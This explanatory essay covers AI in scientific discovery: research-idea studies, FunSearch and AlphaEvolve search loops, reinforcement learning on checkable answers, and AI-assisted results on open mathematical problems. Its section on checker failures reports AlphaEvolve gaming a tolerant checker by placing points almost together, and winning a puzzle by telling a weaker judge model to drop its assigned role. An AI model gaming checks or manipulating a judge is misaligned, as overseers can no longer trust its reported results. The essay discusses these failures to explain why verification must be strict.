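They first confirmed the effect of averaging. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

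Averaging fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still learn the right answer if people write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on a subject then comes from those who understand it. In one set of experiments, each expert knew only 1% of the facts, yet with enough experts the model scored almost perfectly, provided the experts mostly kept to their own subjects. This is how a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law competently. On a subject such as miracle diets, where the people who write the most may not be the best informed, a model could learn false claims in the same way.

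Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, although different experts know the facts needed. One may know who wrote a song and another may know where that songwriter was born, but neither can connect the song to the birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples in which a single expert could combine both facts. The model then answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that doesn't really combine facts.

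The model knew almost all the separate facts but usually failed to combine them. When the researchers let it write out the middle step, it answered more than 60% of the questions correctly. Once it has written down the songwriter's name, it only has to answer an ordinary question that one of the experts could have answered. The model was small by current standards, so the percentages are little guide to how the best models would do, but they do show that a model can learn facts from its reading without being able to connect them.

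People have made discoveries by connecting separate fields. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a link between two groups of medical papers. Some reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others reported that blood is often too thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

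A large language model has been trained on far more medical papers than Swanson could have read. To show that it makes discoveries like his, researchers would need a result that survives an independent check and a literature search that finds nobody had made the connection before. They would also need the prompts, because a researcher who asks whether fish oil might help with Raynaud's has already made the connection. And they would need to count the failures, since a system that generates ten thousand connections will get some right by luck. The most direct test would be to train a second model without one of the two fields and see whether it still makes the discovery.

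Models often propose connecting separate lines of work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to link separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

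Some of this difference probably arises because the models were told to look for gaps across the papers they were given. But if a model proposes a link about half the time regardless of what it has read, the proposal alone is weak evidence that the link has any value.

### What happens when experts test the ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from people and a model. The team paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for getting better results from language models by changing the instructions. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which came from people.

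The reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were nearly the same.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team split them into two groups, the two groups agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 4,000 ideas the model wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

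A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out, either a person's or the model's. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing the source of the idea.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
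|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but when the team counted each project once, the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence is stronger that experts overrated the AI ideas when they had seen only the proposals.

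Both studies used a model from June 2024, so newer work is relevant. *HindSight* (2026) scores ideas by whether they match papers published later. When a system looked up relevant research before writing, 81% of its ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% for a simpler system. A language model used to judge the same ideas found no overall difference between the systems and rated the simpler one's ideas as more novel. Among the ideas from the system that looked up research, those rated more novel tended to match later papers less well.

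That fits the Stanford finding that an idea can sound new without being good. But a score based on what people did next would also penalise a brilliant idea that nobody else was ready to pursue.

Researchers can now automate some of the work of implementing research ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns ideas for training language models into code and runs the experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a program of this kind implemented more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models in one setting. Using the results to find better ideas was less successful. Searches usually stopped producing improvements early on. Reinforcement learning raised the quality of the average idea but not of the best ones, because the models settled on simple ideas.

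*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compared proposals from six models with human research papers. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success. The models' proposals trailed the papers by 11 points overall, whether or not they resembled human work. On execution, they trailed by 8 points when they resembled human work and by 15 when they didn't.

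These results are a fair reason to doubt that models already have better research ideas than scientists do. But they mostly concern typical ideas, and a breakthrough needs only one good idea that somebody recognises. Recognising good ideas was hard in the 2024 study, where the human reviewers did little better than chance and the best model judge agreed with them only 53% of the time.

### Training only on text from before a discovery

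If a current model derives general relativity, that proves very little about its ability to make discoveries, because its training data includes Einstein's work. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. He said he would regard an AI that succeeded as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

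*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version based on rediscovering known breakthroughs. A system could ask for the results of experiments, but only those that were possible when the breakthrough was made. That seems fair, since scientists don't have to make their discoveries by reading alone.

So far the attempts fall well short of what Hassabis described. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer describes a model trained on 22 billion pieces of text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then by reinforcement learning on observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to reason about why the old theory fails. It scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test, and a later version did better. But someone who knew the later physics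 had already picked out the observations that mattered, and picking them out was a large part of the original problem.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model on text from before 1931 and measured how surprising descriptions of later events were to it. Simon Willison's weblog reports that they also raised Hassabis's question as a research goal and tested whether the model could learn to write computer programs. Early results on programming were weak but improving. The model can't be used for the 1911 test because its training text discusses general relativity, but researchers could test it on something discovered after 1930.

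Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. An old book may come with a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. In a test on relativity, even one footnote added later could spoil the result. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for later text by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training data included later text.

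Telling a modern model to act as though it were 1911 doesn't work well, though it would be much cheaper than training one on text from the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such instructions produce convincing historical text. Some models wrote that they were unfamiliar with something "as of 1914", which no one in 1914 would say. The study concluded that only training on text from the period guarantees that nothing later gets in. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, instead rewrote known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, though a model might still recognise them.

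Failure on the 1911 test would be hard to interpret. Modern models train on trillions of pieces of text, and far less survives from before 1911, so a model might fail because it had read too little to reason well about anything. General relativity is also an extreme choice. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it as an example of a discovery made from little data, and nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge as Einstein and didn't find the theory either. A success would mean much more, as long as no later work had leaked into the training data and nobody had steered the model towards the answer.

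Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested testing models on a recent discovery that they shouldn't know about yet. This would let researchers use the strongest models instead of weak ones trained on old books. Open problems have the same advantage, because nobody has published an answer the model could have read.

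## Generating and checking: how search finds new answers

A language model can't copy the answer to an open problem, so it has to guess, and on a hard problem nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Wrong guesses matter much less if a checker can reject them.

### What a checker adds

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

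1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the probability that every try fails. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will probably fail on any one try. But it has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, and more than 99.99% in 10,000.

Those 10,000 tries will contain about ten right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, so solving the problem requires a checker that can identify the right ones. A majority vote couldn't replace the checker, because any common mistake would outnumber the right answer.

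The argument that a model can't do better than the people it learned from is about its typical answers. If the model occasionally produces a better one, a checker lets people find it and use it.

Blind guessing still has limits. If *p* is one in a trillion, a 95% chance of success takes about three trillion independent tries. Tries are also rarely independent, since a model that misreads a problem once may misread it every time. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, reduce these difficulties by building new guesses from the best earlier ones.

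### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In the card game Set, each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three varieties. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest possible collection without a set has 20 of the 81 cards. The cap set problem is to find the largest such collection for any number of features. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest collection anyone had found before 2023 had 496.

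FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards that contains no set, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The researchers first wrote a short program that builds a collection one card at a time, always adding the highest-priority card that would not complete a set. They left FunSearch to work out the rule for assigning priorities, starting from one that gave every card a priority of zero.

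FunSearch then ran a loop. It picked two earlier rules, favouring those with high scores, and showed them to a language model in order of score. The model wrote a new rule. FunSearch ran the program with that rule, checked the resulting collection for sets, and used the number of cards as the rule's score. It discarded rules that crashed, took too long or produced an invalid collection, and stored the rest for later rounds. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

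The team used an existing language model for writing code and didn't train it further on the problem. A computer can confirm the result by checking all 130,816 pairs of cards in the collection, since only one other card would complete a set with any given pair.

FunSearch looked for a program that builds the collection, not for the collection itself. There are far too many possible collections to search directly, but the good ones often have a pattern that a short program can express. People can also read the program, which helped in a related problem where one of FunSearch's rules raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the rule treated the features almost interchangeably, and used that symmetry to improve the bound further.

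### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve uses the same kind of loop with stronger language models. FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines. It also needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

Their best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and AI. The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

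The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows for larger matrices, because computers can also apply the method to blocks within blocks. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, they can apply it five times, which cuts multiplications by about 10%.

AlphaEvolve found the method by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error. The language models proposed changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve ran each new version from many random starting points. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications that version reached and how often it reached that number. The program rounded its numbers to whole or half numbers before the check, so that an approximately correct method couldn't pass. The successful version came after 15 rounds of changes.

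Mathematicians outside Google have since converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only ordinary fractions (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*). They also mention that someone had announced a similar result earlier, which casts some doubt on Google's claim that AlphaEvolve was the first to get below 49 multiplications in this setting.

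Other researchers now use this approach. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve to look for grids with as many ones as possible that avoid certain patterns. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) reported a better bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow as they get larger. The researchers recalculated the bound in exact fractions to avoid the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, and were still preparing to release the code for that check.

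### Sixty-seven problems

You can learn little about how often a method works from a list of its successes. Terence Tao and three colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Some of the matches were on problems that were already solved, or where the best known result probably can't be improved.

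For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that searched for an answer. Each program received the best answer so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. A single slow request to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Early programs tended to make large improvements and later ones small adjustments.

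Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, and beating the published record on one of the easier problems cost a few dollars in language-model fees. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team got comparable results in a day or two, without being experts in many of the fields.

AlphaEvolve still did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. In one case, it kept finding answers well short of the known record. When the researchers told it how good an answer was possible, without showing it how to get there, it immediately found better ones and eventually matched the record. Researchers can't give that hint with certainty when the problem is open.

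Checking that a result is correct doesn't show that it is new. The team thought AlphaEvolve had noticeably improved on one four-dimensional problem, then discovered that two mathematicians had already published nearly the same construction. Tao wrote in his blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve might have got the construction from its training data or found it independently. He was more confident about the results that improved on everything published.

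Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, but they thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. In Boden's terms, it explores, though exploring can turn up things nobody was looking for. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians had AlphaEvolve search for large values of a quantity connected with ways of shuffling cards. They studied the code it produced and recognised that it was building enormous cubes in many dimensions, a structure that had gone unnoticed for about 50 years.

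### Dividing a search among many agents

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A simple way to get more tries is to run many agents at once. A thousand agents can make as many tries in one hour as one agent makes in a thousand hours.

The agents can all attempt the whole problem, or each can take a different approach, with one looking for a proof and another for a counterexample. A coordinating agent can also break the problem into smaller claims and hand them out. A checker helps a great deal here, because agents can build on each other's checked claims without having to trust each other.

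Deciding how much the agents should share is harder. Sharing everything may lead them all to pursue the first promising idea, but without any sharing they repeat one another's work. FunSearch kept several populations of programs, called islands, that developed independently. Every so often it wiped out the worse half of the islands and restarted each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. It typically had 15 processes asking the language model for new programs and 150 scoring them.

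Running more agents usually produces results faster but costs more in total. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat a published record much sooner with 20 parallel processes than with two, but made more requests to the language model overall. They also found that using only the strongest model sometimes worked worse than adding a cheaper one, possibly because the cheaper model's ideas were more varied. Extra agents help less when each step depends on the one before, because those steps can't run at the same time.

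### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the language model unchanged, but developers can also use a checker to train the model to make better guesses.

Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, say eight, including its reasoning. The program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of the eight are right, the average score is 0.25. A simple version of a common method subtracts this average from each score, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

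When attempts are scored on their final answers, nobody has to write out a worked solution. The score doesn't depend on whether a person would have reasoned the same way, so a model can in principle learn methods that no one taught it. Final answers are an imperfect guide, though, because wrong reasoning can produce the right number.

Training also stops working when a problem is too hard. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in eight.

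### Whether this training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The main measure in this dispute is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Ordinary test scores are close to pass@1.

A made-up test with two problems shows how the choice of *k* can reverse a comparison.

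| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the ordinary score, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion adjustable numbers solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. The base models were also already likely to write the reasoning that the trained models used successfully. The researchers concluded that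 current reinforcement learning mainly makes the base model's existing good reasoning more frequent. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, did seem to add new ways of reasoning.

The base models could have solved some questions by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest questions the models solved in one benchmark. The base model's reasoning was correct in at least one attempt on 24 of its 25 questions, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

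Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in "ProRL" (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems the base model failed no matter how many attempts they allowed. "Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs" (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base model, in this case by using a curriculum, which usually starts with easier problems and works up. This could help because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. But in their 2026 experiments, Si and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model's average research idea but not its best ones.

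Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, given enough attempts. By that standard, AlphaZero learned nothing from self-play, because random moves would eventually have produced every game it won. The researchers reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is a fair answer for the models they tested, but it doesn't show that longer training on harder problems would have the same result. Companies also rarely release the base versions of their strongest models for outsiders to compare.

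Reliability also deserves more weight in this dispute, because a model that becomes more reliable at steps it can already do can find proofs it would almost never have found before. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof less than once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time.

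### How checkers fail

A search finds whatever scores well, which may not be what people wanted. Tao and his colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Their checker ignored tiny differences in distance, because computers round their results. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the differences small enough for the checker to ignore. Similarly, if a curve must never drop below zero but the checker tests it only at certain points, a search can find a curve that dips below zero between them.

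The usual remedy is a checker that gives credit only for what it can prove. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best sofa.

Using another language model as part of the checker is risky because the search may find a way to manipulate that model. In one experiment, a weaker language model answered questions in a logic puzzle about a prize behind a door. A reader commenting on *math discovery at scale* pointed out that AlphaEvolve got a perfect score without solving the puzzle, by using a question that told the weaker model to drop its assigned role and answer truthfully.

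A checker can also work perfectly but measure the wrong thing. If a hospital scores appointment schedules by average waiting time, the top-scoring schedule may be one that turns away the patients who would wait longest. In mathematics, the checker often measures only part of the problem. A problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad required finding the smallest number of tiles that would cover a grid in a certain way. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement but had no means of proving that fewer tiles wouldn't work, which a full solution requires.

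Search also does badly when only a full answer earns credit. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries, but without clicks the thief may need all ten billion. Georgiev and colleagues saw this effect in a problem about arranging cylinders so that each one touches all the others. AlphaEvolve did better when the score depended on the distances between the cylinders than it would have if the score had counted how many touched. A proof is more like the lock without clicks, because Lean rejects an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis with one false step just as it rejects nonsense. Mathematicians can get some partial credit by splitting a proof into smaller claims and checking each one, but somebody has to find the right claims first.

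The more guesses a system needs to find a right answer, the stricter its checker has to be. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through one wrong answer in a thousand. If a model is right once in a thousand tries, then 10,000 tries produce about ten right answers and ten wrong ones that pass, and a person can sort through those twenty. If the model is right once in a million tries, it takes about ten million tries to get ten right answers, and about 10,000 wrong ones pass with them.

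Tao said in 2026 that the amount of automation people can profitably use is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is," as quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. He has also said that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless and left people with the work of checking them, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* accepts only two kinds of check in mathematics, a proof that a computer can confirm or certification by an expert. An expert may need days to read one long proof, so a system that relies on experts can't use thousands of guesses.

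## Open mathematical problems solved with AI in 2025 and 2026

A correct answer from an AI may already be known, as happened once with AlphaEvolve. OpenAI staff overlooked this possibility in October 2025, a few months before AI systems began to solve problems that were still open.

### The false start of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

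Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." He marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers, not solved anything new. Weil deleted his post. The searches were still useful, since they could save someone from spending a year on a solved problem.

### The first Erdős results

Problem 728 on Bloom's list was a better case. It asks whether, under certain conditions, one product of factorials can divide another in infinitely many cases. (The factorial of 5, written 5!, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120.) In January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a Lean proof from Harmonic's Aristotle system.

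Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own, after some feedback on a first attempt. People still had to work out what Erdős had meant, because his wording allowed a trivial answer. They also searched for earlier solutions and found similar results with similar proofs, but not the result itself.

In "Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini" (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a system on the 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open. Human experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only in a technical sense, for instance because they exploited loose wording. The other 13 answered the intended question, but for 8 of them the answer was already in the literature. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

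So by early 2026 AI could solve some open problems, but mostly ones that few people had tried. The results from May onwards are harder to dismiss as solutions to neglected problems.

### The unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures

Suppose you draw *n* dots on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. A 10-by-10 grid with one-centimetre spacing has 180 such pairs. In 1946 Erdős showed how to get more by using a finer grid, where dots can be one centimetre apart in many directions. (On a grid, going 5 across covers the same distance as going 3 across and 4 up.) He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* was large enough.

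In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find a family of arrangements that beats *n*¹⁺ᵟ for some fixed δ > 0, however large *n* gets. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it. The problem was well known, and many geometers had worked on it during the 80 years it was open.

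The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about when a calculation can be undone. For example, if a rule turns a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), you can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. This rule's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks a small region, equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that if a rule consists of polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo it.

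Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the conjecture on 19 July while working on it for Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A counterexample is much easier to check than most proofs. Algebra software can multiply out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then show that the rule sends two different inputs to the same output, which means the rule can't be undone.

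Another of Alpöge's results contradicts an influential 1996 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found an object that could not exist according to the paper, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Boris Alexeev, who works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, formally proved a version of the new result. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid cautioned that people had only just begun to digest Alpöge's proof and work out how it relates to the formal one.

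### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. One is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach a point where the equations break down, for example because a speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this blow-up. Under Clay's official description, a solver can win either by proving that blow-up never happens without an outside force, or by giving an example of blow-up, which may include a smooth outside force.

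In September 2026 OpenAI announced an example of a fluid that blows up under an outside force. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a proof in Lean. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about a century of work in total. The result did not settle whether a fluid could blow up without an outside force.

The agents used a general approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock." Another team was close. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted that he and Alpöge had shown blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Mathematicians widely regard that as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

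Buckmaster then alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory," according to Hindustan Times, which also reports that Alpöge had worked on the fluid problem in a personal capacity. The two sides also disagreed about priority and private data.

Lean can't settle this kind of dispute, because it doesn't record who thought of what. The dispute matters more for the people involved than for whether AI can solve open problems. Whoever deserves priority, people and AI systems together found an answer that people had not found alone. Both teams used AI heavily and began from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

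Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement that Scientific American quoted. Understanding AI reports that he and Alpöge announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's on 20 November. The announcement drew little attention because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (2026). The company published more papers on 24 November.

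Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September. This total should be treated as provisional because the manuscripts still need checking. Even when a manuscript has a Lean proof, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Someone also has to search the literature for every manuscript, or the mistake of October 2025 could happen again on a larger scale. Checking all 722 manuscripts would take one expert about fourteen years at a rate of one a week.

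One result in the October release drew particular attention because it brought mathematicians closer to the Riemann hypothesis than most of them had expected.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers are whole numbers above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. They become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million.

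Mathematicians have a good formula for how many primes to expect. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances as far as a million gives about 78,628 primes, and the true number is 78,498. The estimate is therefore too high by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, a claim about how large this error can get. If it is true, the error for any *x* above 2,657 is always less than

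√*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

which is about 550 when *x* is a million.

Bernhard Riemann, a German mathematician, connected the error to what is now known as the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had already shown that the same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about all the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be drawn as points on a plane. He then looked for its zeros, the points where the function equals 0. Some are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann suggested that these other zeros all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is ½.

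Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly like *x* to the power β. When *x* is a trillion, ignoring some smaller factors, a zero on the line adds a wave about a million high, while a zero with real part ¾ would add one about a billion high. A single zero off the line would therefore make the primes far more irregular than they appear to be.

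Computers had confirmed that more than 12 trillion zeros lie on the line. That can't prove the hypothesis, because any of the infinitely many other zeros might be an exception. Mathematicians nevertheless believed it, and they had proved many other theorems by assuming it. A proof therefore confirms all of those theorems. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a proof has no immediate practical use.

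### Two results that came close

Before 2026, mathematicians had slowly raised the share of zeros they could prove lie on the line. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many do. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that the share was at least a third, and Brian Conrey raised this to two fifths in 1989. Later work raised it to 41.6%.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised it to 67.2%. Claude produced this result, mentioned earlier, without being asked for it, during a failed attempt to settle the hypothesis itself. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was an internal research version of Claude and that two mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined its work. Eric Easley worked with Claude on a Lean version, which Anthropic says passed comparator, a tool that tests whether a Lean file proves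 the theorem it is supposed to. All three men work for Anthropic, so the Lean proof is better evidence than the mathematicians' approval.

Even a share of 100% wouldn't have proved the hypothesis, because the share is a long-run figure and exceptions can become so rare that their share shrinks to zero. For example, perfect squares make up 0% of the whole numbers in this sense, yet there are infinitely many of them. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

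OpenAI's October result proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zeros come closer than some fixed distance to the edges of the strip. Before then, nobody had ruled out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that AI had already shown every zero to be within 3/8 of the line, with a real part between 1/8 and 7/8. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime. He found the full proof, six weeks later, "several orders of magnitude more shocking."

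### Who supplied which step

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website, along with the Lean code. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he and Claude had worked on it for about six weeks. The note also explains where the idea came from.

In 1969 the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a statement similar to the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, where there are only finitely many numbers. For example, if two numbers count as equal when they leave the same remainder after division by 101, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 should have about 101 solutions. The theorem guarantees that the true number differs from 101 by at most 2√101, or about 20. The square root has the same role here as in the count of primes.

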